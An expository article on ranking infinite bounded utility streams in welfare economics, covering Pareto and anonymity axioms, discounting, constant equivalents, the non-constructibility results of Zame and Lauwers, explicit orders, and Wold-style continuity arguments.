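# Weak orders and constant equivalents: ranking infinite, bounded utility streams

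## Streams, preference orders and constant equivalents: the basic notions

A utility stream is an infinite sequence of numbers giving the level of well-being at each date. Economists use streams to study choices whose effects have no clear end point, such as how much a society should save or how fast it may deplete a forest. Each policy leads to a stream, so choosing between policies means ranking streams. Adding up the entries is little help, because most interesting streams have infinite totals, and two streams with infinite totals can still differ in ways that matter. Economists usually discount instead, giving each entry less weight than the one before it by a fixed proportion. Discounted totals are finite, but the distant future has almost no weight in them.

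The axiomatic approach goes back to work by the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1960, according to the survey by Lauwers (2014), *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*. Researchers state conditions that a reasonable ranking should meet, then work out which rankings, if any, meet them all. A convenient tool is the constant equivalent of a stream, the utility level that would be exactly as good as the stream if it held at every date forever.

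### What the numbers in a stream stand for

A stream is a sequence x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …), with date 0 as the present. The entry xₜ can be the utility that a single decision maker obtains at date t, as in Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, or the utility of a separate generation. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, suppose that infinitely many generations live one after another without overlap, and that the problem of aggregating welfare within each generation is already solved. Lauwers takes xₜ to be a generation's average well-being, ignores distribution within the generation and holds population size fixed.

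The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, but an axiom may be more appealing under one than the other. Someone who would rather have a pleasure today than next year is merely impatient. A planner who gives the same pleasure more weight because an earlier generation enjoys it is favouring some people over others. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Lauwers quotes, held that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness.

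The entries are levels of utility, not sums of money. Dong-Xuan and Bich stress that their theory concerns how people weigh satisfaction and discomfort at different times, not how they view the timing of payments. Money next year is worth less than money today partly because money earns interest, and partly because people who expect to be richer will get less out of it. Neither reason applies to utility. An entry of 1 at date 40 stands for as much well-being as an entry of 1 at date 0, so anyone who gives it less weight does so only because it comes later. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, also set aside the question of how anyone arrives at the utilities. Setting it aside assumes a lot, since, as Lauwers notes, levels must at least be comparable across generations, and a rule that averages them also needs differences to be comparable.

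A stream is bounded if all its entries lie between two finite limits. One reason to consider only bounded streams is that the Earth's resources are limited, so consumption and the utility it generates cannot grow without end. In *A Not so Myopic Axiomatization of Discounting*, Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2018) take this argument from the economist Truman Bewley. Another reason is that a bounded stream always has a finite discounted sum, while an unbounded one may not. For example, if xₜ = 2ᵗ and each date counts for 0.9 of the one before, the discounted terms are 1, 1.8, 3.24 and so on, and their sum is infinite.

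The restriction may be hard to avoid. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, point out that Koopmans's axioms force the utility function to be bounded if they are imposed on all consumption programmes. Koopmans had not foreseen this. They avoid the bound by ranking fewer programmes.

Mathematicians call the set of all bounded streams ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") and measure distance in it by the sup norm: the distance between x and y is the least upper bound of the gaps |xₜ − yₜ| over all dates. Three simple streams make good test cases:

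- a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …), which alternates for ever;
- b = (0, …, 0, 1, 1, 1, …), with ten zeros and then ones for ever;
- c = (1, 0, 0, 0, …), with a single good date and nothing afterwards.

The distance between b and the stream of zeros is 1, and it would still be 1 if the ones began only after a million zeros. Two streams are close in this sense only if they are close at every date, however remote.

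### Dominance, preference and representation

Some pairs of streams are easy to compare. Write x ≥ y if xₜ ≥ yₜ at every date, x > y if x ≥ y and the two streams differ at some date, and x ≫ y if xₜ > yₜ at every date. Then a > c, because a has further ones at dates 2, 4, 6 and so on, where c has zeros. But a ≫ c fails, since both streams begin with 1. The constant stream (2, 2, 2, …) is strictly higher than all three test streams at every date, so the relation ≫ holds in each case. Even when x ≫ y, the gap between the streams can shrink towards zero, as it does for (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) and (0, 0, 0, …).

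Dominance leaves most pairs unranked. For example, it does not rank a and b, because a is higher than b at date 0 and lower at date 11. Choosing between such streams requires a preference relation ≽, where x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not; indifference, x ∼ y, means that both hold. The relation is complete if x ≽ y or y ≽ x for every pair of streams. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. A weak order is a relation that is both complete and transitive. In the literature on generations it is called a social welfare order, as in Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*.

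The relation ≥ is transitive but, as a and b show, not complete. Filling its gaps by preferring whichever stream is higher at more dates is natural but breaks transitivity. Suppose three streams repeat the blocks 3, 2, 1; 2, 1, 3; and 1, 3, 2, respectively. The first stream is higher than the second at two dates in every three. The second beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the first, so the preferences form a cycle and none of the three streams is best.

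A representation of a weak order is a function W that assigns each stream a real number so that W(x) ≥ W(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Decision theorists use the term in the same sense for gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a utility function represents a person's preferences if one lottery has at least as high an expected utility as another exactly when the person weakly prefers it. For streams, the utilities xₜ are inputs fixed in advance, while W(x) is a value assigned to the whole stream.

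Some weak orders on streams have no representation, and those that have one have many. For example, if W represents a ranking, so does W³, because cubing preserves the order of numbers. A single value, such as W(x) = 8, therefore has no meaning by itself.

### Efficiency and equal treatment

Almost everyone who writes about streams wants the ranking to respect dominance to some degree. The mildest such condition, monotonicity, requires x ≽ y whenever x ≥ y, so a must be at least as good as c. A ranking on which all streams tie would satisfy this condition, so Dong-Xuan and Bich also require the constant stream 1 to be strictly better than the constant stream 0.

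Weak Pareto is the condition that x ≫ y implies x ≻ y, so it puts (2, 2, 2, …) strictly above a. It rules out some familiar criteria, such as ranking streams by their lowest level (strictly, by the greatest lower bound of their entries). That rule is monotone, but it ranks (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) no higher than a stream of zeros, although every generation is better off in the first stream. Lauwers accepts this violation of weak Pareto and suggests that such a rule may still serve as a first filter, with a further criterion to choose among the streams it leaves tied.

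Strong Pareto asks for more: x > y implies x ≻ y, so a gain at one date is enough if no other date loses. Here a must be strictly better than c. If one ranks streams by their first entry alone, weak Pareto holds but strong Pareto fails, because a and c both start with 1 and therefore tie. (Greinecker and Nielsen use the name strict Pareto for the same condition.)

Finite anonymity is a condition of fairness between dates. Rearranging a stream's entries at finitely many dates must give a stream exactly as good as the original. So c ∼ (0, 1, 0, 0, …), because it cannot matter whether the one generation with utility 1 comes first or second. Dong-Xuan and Bich call the condition patience. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) differ at every date, so no finite rearrangement turns one into the other, and finite anonymity does not force a tie between them. Strong anonymity, which Dubey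 and Laguzzi define by allowing every permutation of the dates, does force a tie.

Finite anonymity and strong Pareto together settle comparisons that neither settles alone. If we exchange b's zeros at dates 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for its ones at dates 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19, the new stream is as good as b by finite anonymity. It has a one wherever a does, and also at dates 21, 23, 25 and so on, where a has zeros. By strong Pareto it is strictly better than a, and by transitivity so is b. Since a is strictly better than c, every weak order that satisfies both axioms must rank the test streams b ≻ a ≻ c. How much else the two axioms can settle together is contested. The tension between Pareto conditions and anonymity is the main source of the impossibility results in the survey by Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*.

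### The constant equivalent

For any number θ there is a constant stream (θ, θ, θ, …), and the set of all constant streams is called the diagonal. The constant equivalent of a stream x is the number I(x) whose constant stream is indifferent to x. Whether every stream has a constant equivalent depends on the continuity properties of the ranking. Bleichrodt and colleagues assume this property as a separate axiom, which they call constant-equivalence.

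Under weak Pareto, a stream x has at most one constant equivalent, I(x). If it had two, both constant streams would be indifferent to x and hence to each other, but weak Pareto makes the higher one strictly better. If every stream has a constant equivalent, then I represents the preference order, meaning that x ≽ y exactly when I(x) ≥ I(y). If x ≽ y, the constant stream at I(x) is at least as good as the one at I(y), because each is indifferent to its original stream, so I(x) cannot be the lower number. Conversely, if I(x) ≥ I(y), the constant stream at I(x) is at least as good as the one at I(y), so x ≽ y. If the order is also monotone, I(x) lies between the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound of the entries of x.

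The constant equivalent resembles an older concept in the theory of risk, the certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount of money that would give a person the same expected utility as the gamble. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Certainty Equivalent Wealth* lets the user see how this amount changes with the odds. A lottery described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pays $100 with a 50 per cent chance, $200 with a 20 per cent chance and $300 with a 30 per cent chance, for an average of $180. For someone whose utility is the square root of money, the lottery's expected utility is about 13.02, so its certainty equivalent is 13.02 squared, or roughly $170.

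A constant equivalent does for variation over time what a certainty equivalent does for variation over outcomes, and Chambers and Echenique use this similarity to treat dates as if they were states of the world. The two cases differ, however, because only one outcome of a lottery happens, while every entry of a stream does. Also, the $10 gap between $180 and $170 comes from the curvature of the utility of money, which the entries of a utility stream already take into account. So if someone values an uneven stream below the weighted average of its entries, the reason must be that they dislike unevenness between dates.

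Discounted utility gives the simplest worked case. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of an entry shrinks with each further date. The constant equivalent is then

I(x) = (1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …).

The factor 1 − δ makes the weights sum to one, so a steady level of 1 has value 1 whatever the discount factor. Without it, the same stream would have value 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99, and people who disagree about δ could not compare their valuations directly. At δ = 0.9 the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. One can read them as the probabilities of drawing each date at random. The constant equivalent of a stream of zeros and ones is then the probability of drawing a date with a one.

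For a, the dates with a one have total weight (1 − δ)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + δ). For b, the dates from 10 onwards have total weight δ¹⁰.

| Stream | Constant equivalent under discounting | Value at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | 1/(1 + δ) | 0.526 |
| b = ten zeros, then ones for ever | δ¹⁰ | 0.349 |
| c = (1, 0, 0, …) | 1 − δ | 0.1 |

An example from Lauwers shows why it is useful to have a number in the stream's own units. A society can live off a forest sustainably, with utility 0.25 in every generation. Or it can hold back for n generations at utility 0.1, cut at full capacity for the next n at utility 1, and leave nothing to anyone after that. With δ = 0.9 and n = 8, the plan that destroys the forest has a constant equivalent of 0.302. A planner who discounts at that rate must therefore consider it as good as a steady 0.302 for ever, and better than the sustainable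 0.25, although everyone from the seventeenth generation onwards has zero. Lauwers takes the example as a reason to look for alternatives to discounting. The problem remains at discount rates lower than the 11 per cent per generation that δ = 0.9 implies, which is steep. With a suitably longer n, the destructive plan still has a constant equivalent of about 0.30.

The ranking of the test streams depends on the discount factor. At δ = 0.9 the order is a ≻ b ≻ c, which contradicts the order b ≻ a ≻ c that finite anonymity and strong Pareto require. The stream b ranks first once δ exceeds about 0.936, and at δ = 0.99 the values of a and b are 0.503 and 0.904. Finite anonymity still fails however close δ comes to 1, because c has value 1 − δ, while (0, 1, 0, 0, …) has the smaller value δ(1 − δ).

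## Complete and transitive rankings of infinite streams: which exist and which can be written down

Weak orders on streams are easy to find. Discounted utility gives one for every discount factor, and ranking streams by their first entry alone gives another. It is harder to find one that also satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The rankings that follow naturally from those two axioms leave many pairs of streams unranked. Mathematicians have proved that complete versions of these rankings exist, but also that nobody can write one down.

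### Natural rankings leave gaps

Dominance ranks more pairs if one may first rearrange finitely many entries. A stream x is then at least as good as y if x ≥ y* for some finite rearrangement y* of y. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004), in *The Possibility of Ordering Infinite Utility Streams*, call this the Suppes grading principle, after the philosopher Patrick Suppes. It implies the order b ≻ a ≻ c for the test streams.

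The grading principle cannot compare a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with a′ = (0, 1, 0, 1, …). A finite rearrangement of a′ leaves all late entries in place, so at late dates it still has ones where a has zeros and zeros where a has ones. The principle also cannot compare a with a constant stream at any level strictly between 0 and 1, because a is infinitely often above that level and infinitely often below it. It therefore does not help find a constant equivalent for a.

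The overtaking criterion compares running totals. Let D(T) = (x₀ − y₀) + (x₁ − y₁) + … + (x_T − y_T) be the lead of x over y at date T. Then

x ≻ y exactly when lim inf D(T) > 0 as T → ∞.

In words, from some date on the total of x stays ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, takes this version from Ariel Rubinstein. The total of b passes that of a at date 21 and stays ahead, so b ≻ a. The criterion also ranks a above every constant stream with value less than 1/2 and below every constant stream with value greater than 1/2, which is much more than the grading principle can do.

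It still has gaps. For example, it cannot rank d = (1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) against a′. The lead of d is 1/2 at date 0, −1/2 at date 1, 1/2 at date 2, and so on, so neither stream stays ahead. Comparing long-run averages does not help, because the average lead tends to zero.

### Filling the gaps

In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order can be completed. A partial order is a transitive ranking that has no ties between distinct items but may leave pairs unranked. The economist Kenneth Arrow later stated a variant for rankings with ties. The central step takes a transitive ranking that does not compare x and y and adds the preference x ≻ y. Transitivity then requires ranking everything at least as good as x above everything that y is at least as good as. These additions cannot produce a contradiction, because a cycle would arise only if y had already been at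 least as good as x.

In *Equity Among Generations*, Svensson (1980) proved that complete rankings can treat infinitely many generations equally. The proof uses Szpilrajn's theorem to complete the grading principle while keeping all its strict preferences and ties. Raising one entry therefore still makes a stream strictly better, and rearranging finitely many entries still leaves it equally good, so the completed ranking is a weak order that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

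Bossert and colleagues added the converse, that every weak order with these two properties is a completion of the grading principle. The two axioms therefore settle exactly the comparisons that the grading principle settles. Some of the orders rank a above a′, some rank a′ above a, and some rank them equally.

Anyone who tries to carry out the proof soon finds out why it does not lead to a particular ranking.

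1. Take an unranked pair, say a and a′. Both a ≻ a′ and a′ ≻ a are compatible with the axioms, and the proof contains no rule for deciding between them. Someone simply has to pick.
2. The pick settles some other pairs through transitivity. For instance, every stream that dominates a now ranks above every stream that a′ dominates. Many pairs remain open, and each needs a pick of its own unless an earlier one happens to settle it.
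3. There are uncountably many open pairs. No sequence of picks, not even an infinite one, gets to the end of them.
4. The proof therefore stops picking. It considers all transitive extensions at once and uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to conclude that at least one of them admits no further extension. That one must be complete, because otherwise step 1 would extend it.

Under the axiom of choice, any collection of non-empty sets has a function that selects one member from each, but the axiom gives no way to find that function. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, recalls that the mathematician Hermann Weyl compared non-constructive existence proofs to announcing that a treasure exists without saying where it is.

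One can also combine all the picks in a single object, a free ultrafilter, which classifies every set of dates as large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and finite sets are small. Let x be at least as good as y if the dates at which the running total of x is at least that of y form a large set. Lauwers shows that this gives a weak order with strong Pareto and finite anonymity. It even compares d with a′, because the total of d is ahead at even dates, that of a′ is ahead at odd dates, and one of these two sets of dates must be large. The definition doesn't determine which one, and proving that a free ultrafilter exists requires some form of the axiom of choice.

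### Why nobody can write the order down

Svensson's proof uses the axiom of choice. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel, who studied ultrafilter rankings in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* (2003), conjectured that this was unavoidable because no weak order satisfying even weak Pareto and finite anonymity can be described explicitly. Zame and Lauwers confirmed this at about the same time by very different methods, though Lauwers assumed a slightly stronger Pareto condition.

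Zame's argument uses probability and is shortest for streams of zeros and ones under strong Pareto. We choose each entry of two streams x and y by a separate fair coin toss and assume that the ranking is measurable, meaning that the set of pairs with x ≽ y has a well-defined probability.

Finite anonymity implies that rearranging finitely many entries of either stream does not affect whether x ≻ y. The Hewitt–Savage zero-one law then implies that x ≻ y has probability 0 or 1. The same is true of y ≻ x, and the two probabilities are equal by symmetry. They cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and almost all pairs of streams tie. Hence some stream z ties with almost every stream.

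By strong Pareto, flipping the first entry of a stream that ties with z makes it strictly better or strictly worse, so the flipped stream does not tie with z. Flipping the first entry does not change probabilities, so the set of flipped streams also has probability 1. Two disjoint sets cannot both have probability 1, so the ranking is not measurable.

A 1970 result by the logician Robert Solovay makes this decisive. He built a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable and the usual axioms hold, except that a weaker principle, dependent choice, replaces the axiom of choice. Dependent choice allows an infinite sequence of choices, each of which may depend on the one before. According to Zame, almost all of formal economics and all of classical analysis need nothing stronger. In Solovay's model no Paretian, anonymous weak order exists, so ordinary economic mathematics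 cannot prove that there is one.

Zame also makes precise what "explicit" means. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove of any ranking defined by a formula that it satisfies both conditions. (A formula might still happen to pick out such a ranking. The theorem excludes a proof, from the standard axioms, that it does.)

In 2025 Greinecker and Nielsen showed that a ranking can satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity and still strictly rank almost all pairs of streams. This refuted Zame's further claim that any ranking that treats dates equally, measurable or not, leaves almost all pairs tied or unranked. If the claim had been true, such rankings would have been nearly useless even to someone who could consult them. Greinecker and Nielsen grouped each stream with all its finite rearrangements and applied Szpilrajn's theorem to these classes, which yields a ranking with no ties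 between different classes. Each class is countable, so two randomly drawn streams belong to the same class with probability zero. Svensson's method differs only in that it may add ties while completing the ranking.

Zame correctly showed that the set of pairs with x ≻ y contains no measurable set of positive probability, and likewise for y ≻ x, but made the small mistake of inferring that the union of the two sets contains none either. The inference is valid when both sets are measurable, and the other theorems stand because they use the claim only in that case. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, the published version of the counterexample, adds that in the new order the set of pairs with x ≻ y has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, which is as far from measurable as a set can be. The probability that x ≻ y is therefore undefined, even though the order strictly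 ranks almost every pair.

Lauwers's proof uses non-Ramsey sets and needs no probability. Frank Ramsey proved in 1928 that if every pair of whole numbers is coloured red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The same need not hold if every infinite set of numbers is coloured instead. In some colourings, every infinite set contains infinite subsets of both colours. The red sets in such a colouring form a non-Ramsey set.

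Simple rules do not produce a non-Ramsey set. For example, if a set is coloured red when its smallest member is even, then all infinite subsets of the even numbers are red, whereas a non-Ramsey set requires every infinite set to have infinite subsets of both colours. The logician Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that non-Ramsey sets do not exist in Solovay's model, so proving that they exist also requires more than dependent choice.

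A Paretian, anonymous weak order would supply such a colouring. Read an infinite set S as a list of dates at which two streams take turns. The "opener" has ones from the first date in S until just before the second, the "follower" has ones from the second until just before the third, and so on. Whichever stream is not having its turn has zeros. Colour S red if the order strictly prefers the follower, and blue otherwise. Every infinite S then contains an infinite subset of the other colour:

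- If S is red, delete its first date. The old follower now opens, and its rival has lost a run of ones. The order still prefers the old follower, so the smaller set is blue.
- If S is blue because the order prefers the opener, delete the first date, which turns the old opener into the follower. Then delete enough later dates for one of its turns to run on through several of its rival's, until it has gained more ones than it lost. By finite anonymity and monotonicity it is at least as good as before, and its rival is no better. The smaller set is red.
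- If S is blue because the two tie, delete pairs of dates again and again, so that the follower takes over infinitely many of the opener's ones. Pareto breaks the tie, and the smaller set is red.

Lauwers requires strict preference only when utility rises at infinitely many dates. This condition, intermediate Pareto, is weaker than strong Pareto, so Lauwers's result covers more orders than Zame's on zero-one streams. When utilities range over the interval [0, 1], Zame's result is more general because it requires only weak Pareto. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) shows that the existence of a non-measurable or a non-Ramsey set does not guarantee a Paretian, anonymous order, so such an order requires strictly more of the axiom of choice than either kind of set.

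In 2004, Bossert and colleagues found the existence results very encouraging. They regarded continuity and numerical representation, which these orders lack, as technical requirements with no ethical content. They also pointed out that some of their orders violate these requirements only when two streams differ at infinitely many dates. For instance, a planner who extends utilitarianism can add up the differences when there are finitely many. This is somewhat reassuring, but a decision about savings or a forest usually changes utility at every later date, and those are the comparisons that a theory of infinite streams was meant to handle.

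### Orders that one can write down

An explicit weak order cannot have all the properties of Svensson's order. In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) keep strong Pareto but use strong equity instead of finite anonymity as their fairness condition. Strong equity applies when two streams differ at only two dates and the same date is worse off in both. It ranks the stream that gives more to the worse-off date higher, however much the other date loses.

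They construct an explicit order whenever the possible utility levels are well-ordered, which means that every non-empty set of levels has a lowest member. Any finite set of levels qualifies, and so does the infinite set 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on. The construction turns each stream into a table of zeros and ones. Each level except the highest serves as a threshold. For each threshold and date, the table has a 1 if utility at that date is at or below the threshold and a 0 if it is above. Two streams' tables are compared from the lowest threshold upwards, and from the earliest date onwards within each threshold. The stream with the 0 at the first difference ranks higher.

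Suppose the levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let x = (2, 1, 0, 0, …) and y = (3, 0, 0, 0, …). The streams differ only at the first two dates. Strong equity requires x ≻ y, because the second date has the lower level of the two in both streams, and its level is higher in x.

| Threshold | Code of x | Code of y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 1, 1, … |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 1, 1, … |
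| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 1, 1, … |

The codes first differ at threshold 0 and date 1, where x's code has the 0, so x ranks higher. The codes favour y at threshold 2, but the earlier difference has already decided the ranking. Comparing thresholds before dates protects the worst-off date, whereas an ordinary date-by-date comparison would have chosen y because 3 exceeds 2 at date 0.

The order is less fair between dates than this suggests. Exchanging the first two entries of x gives (1, 2, 0, 0, …). The codes agree at threshold 0, but at threshold 1 and date 0 the original x has the 0, so x is strictly better than its rearrangement and finite anonymity fails. With only the levels 0 and 1, there is a single threshold, and the order favours the stream with a 1 at the first date where the two differ. It ranks the test streams a ≻ c ≻ b, so a single good date at the start outweighs a 1 at every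 date from date 10 onwards. Even discounting at δ = 0.9 puts b above c.

The construction fails if the levels contain an infinite descending sequence, as the interval [0, 1] does with 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. Let u = (1, 1/4, 1/5, 1/8, …) and v = (1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 1/7, …), each continuing in the same pattern. Then u has the better code at threshold 1/2, v at 1/4, u at 1/6, v at 1/8, and so on. The codes have no lowest threshold at which they differ, so the comparison cannot begin.

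No other construction would do better, because Dubey and Laguzzi prove that, on such a set of levels, any weak order satisfying strong equity and mere monotonicity yields a non-Ramsey set. In their proof, two streams again take turns, but later turns are longer and at lower utility levels, so that strong equity can replace the finite anonymity that Lauwers uses.

An explicit order need not have an explicit numerical formula. With seven utility levels, there is an explicit real-valued function that satisfies strong equity. With eight, the threshold codes still give an explicit order, but any real-valued function that satisfies strong equity yields a non-Ramsey set.

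A planner who insists on finite anonymity can weaken Pareto instead. In their other paper of 2026, Dubey and Laguzzi require strict improvement only when no date is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. An explicit order then exists exactly when the set of levels contains no copy of the integers, meaning no subset ordered like the integers, with neither a largest nor a smallest element. For streams of zeros and ones, their order ranks streams with fewer zeros higher, and all streams with infinitely many zeros tie. So b, with ten zeros, comes first, while a and c tie, although a has infinitely many more good dates than c. The interval [0, 1] contains a copy of the integers (…, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …), so no explicit order satisfies even this weaker combination on the domain that economists mostly use.

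### Should the ranking be complete?

A planner can choose a over a′ without judging a to be at least as good. The need to choose, which is the usual argument for completeness, therefore doesn't require a complete ranking. A completion of the grading principle ranks the two streams, but it does so without any principle beyond those that left them unranked, and no one can find out how it ranks them.

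The alternative is unanimity over several utility functions. Choose a set of functions W, each of which ranks all streams, and let x ≽ y if and only if W(x) ≥ W(y) for every W in the set. This relation is transitive, and it is explicit if the set is. It leaves two streams unranked exactly when some functions in the set rank them in opposite orders. For example, let the set contain discounted utility at δ = 0.9 and at δ = 0.99. Both functions put c last, but they rank a and b in opposite orders, so a and b stay unranked.

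Comparing a stream with constant streams now gives a range of levels instead of a single number. The stream b is better than any constant level below 0.349 and worse than any above 0.904, but it is not ranked against the levels in between. For a, the range runs only from 0.503 to 0.526. The width of the range is useful because it measures how much a stream's value depends on a discount factor that people disagree about, and a complete order would hide that dependence.

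A more patient version, which Zame also lists, compares streams only at discount factors close to 1, with x ≻ y if x has the higher discounted sum for every δ between some δ₀ and 1. It ranks b above a. It also ranks d above a′, a pair that overtaking could not compare, because d's discounted sum exceeds that of a′ by 1/2 − δ + δ² − …, or (1 − δ)/(2(1 + δ)), which is positive whenever δ is below 1. But it violates finite anonymity, as every discounted sum does.

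Equal treatment does have its own unanimity rule, the grading principle. Its completions can rank any pair it leaves open either way, so its comparisons are exactly those on which all Paretian, anonymous weak orders agree. A planner can therefore use every comparison these orders share without having to find any of the orders. This avoids arbitrary verdicts but leaves a serious gap, because the planner cannot say whether a is better than a constant stream of 0.01. Giving every stream a constant equivalent requires completeness at least in comparisons with constant streams, and some further principle to settle those comparisons.

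### Should it be transitive?

Objections to transitivity come mainly from how people choose. Ok and Masatlioglu (2003), in *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, describe a person who prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. They don't find this very odd. To this person, an extra $50 makes up for one more week of waiting, but an extra $150 doesn't make up for two.

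Their model, a form of relative discounting, allows such cycles because the cost of a delay depends on both dates in the comparison. A prize x at date t is at least as good as a prize y at date s exactly when

U(x) ≥ U(y) + φ(s, t),

where U is the utility of the prize and φ(s, t) adjusts for the difference in timing. It is zero if the dates coincide and negative if y comes later. To reproduce the cycle, measure utility in dollars and let a delay of one week cost 40 and a delay of two weeks cost 160. Seen from today, the $250 is worth only 90, less than $100 in hand. Yet $250 beats $200 a week earlier by 210 to 200, and $200 next week beats $100 today by 160 to 100. The cycle arises because waiting two weeks costs more than waiting one week twice. If the costs of successive delays added up, there would be no cycle.

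Much of the extensive experimental evidence against constant discounting is consistent with transitivity. Most people seem to prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in a year and a day to $100 in a year. A discount rate that falls with delay explains this pattern without cycles. Rubinstein's explanation does allow cycles, because people compare only the prizes if the dates seem similar, and only the dates if the prizes seem similar. Direct evidence of intransitive choice was scarce when Ok and Masatlioglu wrote, though they single out work by Roelofsma and Read from 2000 as quite convincing.

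Even if the evidence is as good as they think, it concerns single dated prizes, and Ok and Masatlioglu stress that their theory does not extend to streams. More importantly, transitivity in welfare economics is a normative axiom, a condition on how a planner ought to rank streams. People's failure to meet it counts against it no more than common errors in arithmetic count against the rules of addition. The person in the example would pay a dollar to swap $100 today for $200 next week, another to swap that for $250 in two weeks, and a third to get back to $100 today, ending up with the original prize and three dollars less.

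Giving up transitivity would not remove all the conflicts between axioms either. Bossert and colleagues cite a result by Suzumura and Shinotsuka about the strict transfer principle, which favours moving utility from a better-off date to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. This principle conflicts with strong Pareto and continuity even if the ranking is only required to have no cycles. If a ranking does have a cycle, such as x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x, no constant equivalents can agree with it, because they would have to satisfy the impossible condition I(x) > I(y) > I(z) > I(x).

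## When every stream has a constant equivalent

A complete and transitive ranking can still leave a stream without a constant equivalent, because every constant stream may be either strictly better or strictly worse than it. Monotonicity and a mild continuity condition together rule this out. The proof develops an idea from the 1940s, when economists began to ask why preferences should have a utility function.

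### Wold's method

After Vilfredo Pareto and Irving Fisher introduced indifference surfaces, economists took for granted that these surfaces came from a utility function. The statistician Herman Wold seems to have been the first to see that this required explicit assumptions, according to a remark by Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn quoted in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2021).

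In 1943 Wold studied bundles of finitely many goods. The diagonal consists of the bundles with equal amounts of every good. If a consumer is indifferent between each bundle and exactly one bundle on the diagonal, the amount of each good in the diagonal bundle can serve as the utility of the original bundle. For example, if the consumer is indifferent between (1, 4) and (2, 2), both have utility 2. This number becomes the constant equivalent of a stream when we replace goods with dates and amounts with utility levels.

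The method works only if every indifference class meets the diagonal. Wold ensured this with a continuity assumption, which Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022) restate in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*. The main part of the assumption is that if x, y and z are bundles with x ≻ z ≻ y, every unbroken curve from x to y passes through a point indifferent to z. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is such a curve. If z is worse than (1, 1) and better than (0, 0), some bundle on the diagonal between them must therefore be exactly as good as z.

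When the economist Gerard Debreu generalised Wold's theorem in 1954, he called its assumptions restrictive and singled out the limitation to finite-dimensional space. In *On representation of monotone preference orders in a sequence space* (2013), Tapan Mitra and Kemal Ozbek showed that the diagonal method works equally well with infinitely many dates, using a condition called scalar continuity. It requires that, for each stream, the set of constant levels at least as good as the stream and the set of those at most as good both be closed.

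### Why some constant stream must be exactly as good

Let x be a stream whose entries all lie between m and M. Let A be the set of levels in [m, M] whose constant streams are at least as good as x, and let B be the set of levels in [m, M] whose constant streams are at most as good as x.

1. By monotonicity, the constant stream at M is at least as good as x and the one at m is at most as good. So M is in A, m is in B, and neither set is empty.
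2. By completeness, every level in the interval belongs to A, to B or to both.
3. By scalar continuity, both sets are closed, which means that they contain their limits. If the constant streams at 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on are all at least as good as x, then so is the one at 0.5.
4. An interval is connected, so two non-empty closed sets cannot cover it without sharing a point. To find one, let s be the lowest level in A, which exists because A is closed. If s = m, then s is also in B by step 1. If s is higher than m, every level from m up to s is outside A and therefore in B. These levels come arbitrarily close to s, and B is closed, so s is in B.

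The constant stream at s is at least as good as x and at most as good as x, so the two are equally good. For the alternating stream a under discounting at δ = 0.9, A runs from 0.526 to 1 and B runs from 0 to 0.526. Their common point, 0.526, is the constant equivalent of a.

These steps don't require transitivity, which matters only when someone uses the constant equivalents of two streams to rank them. Suppose a planner ranks the earlier streams that repeat the blocks 3, 2, 1; 2, 1, 3; and 1, 3, 2 against each other by counting the dates at which each is higher, and compares all other pairs by their long-run averages (or by the lower limit of the running average if it does not converge). Every stream then has a constant equivalent, and for each of these three it is 2. Yet the planner ranks the three in a cycle, so equal constant equivalents do not mean indifference.

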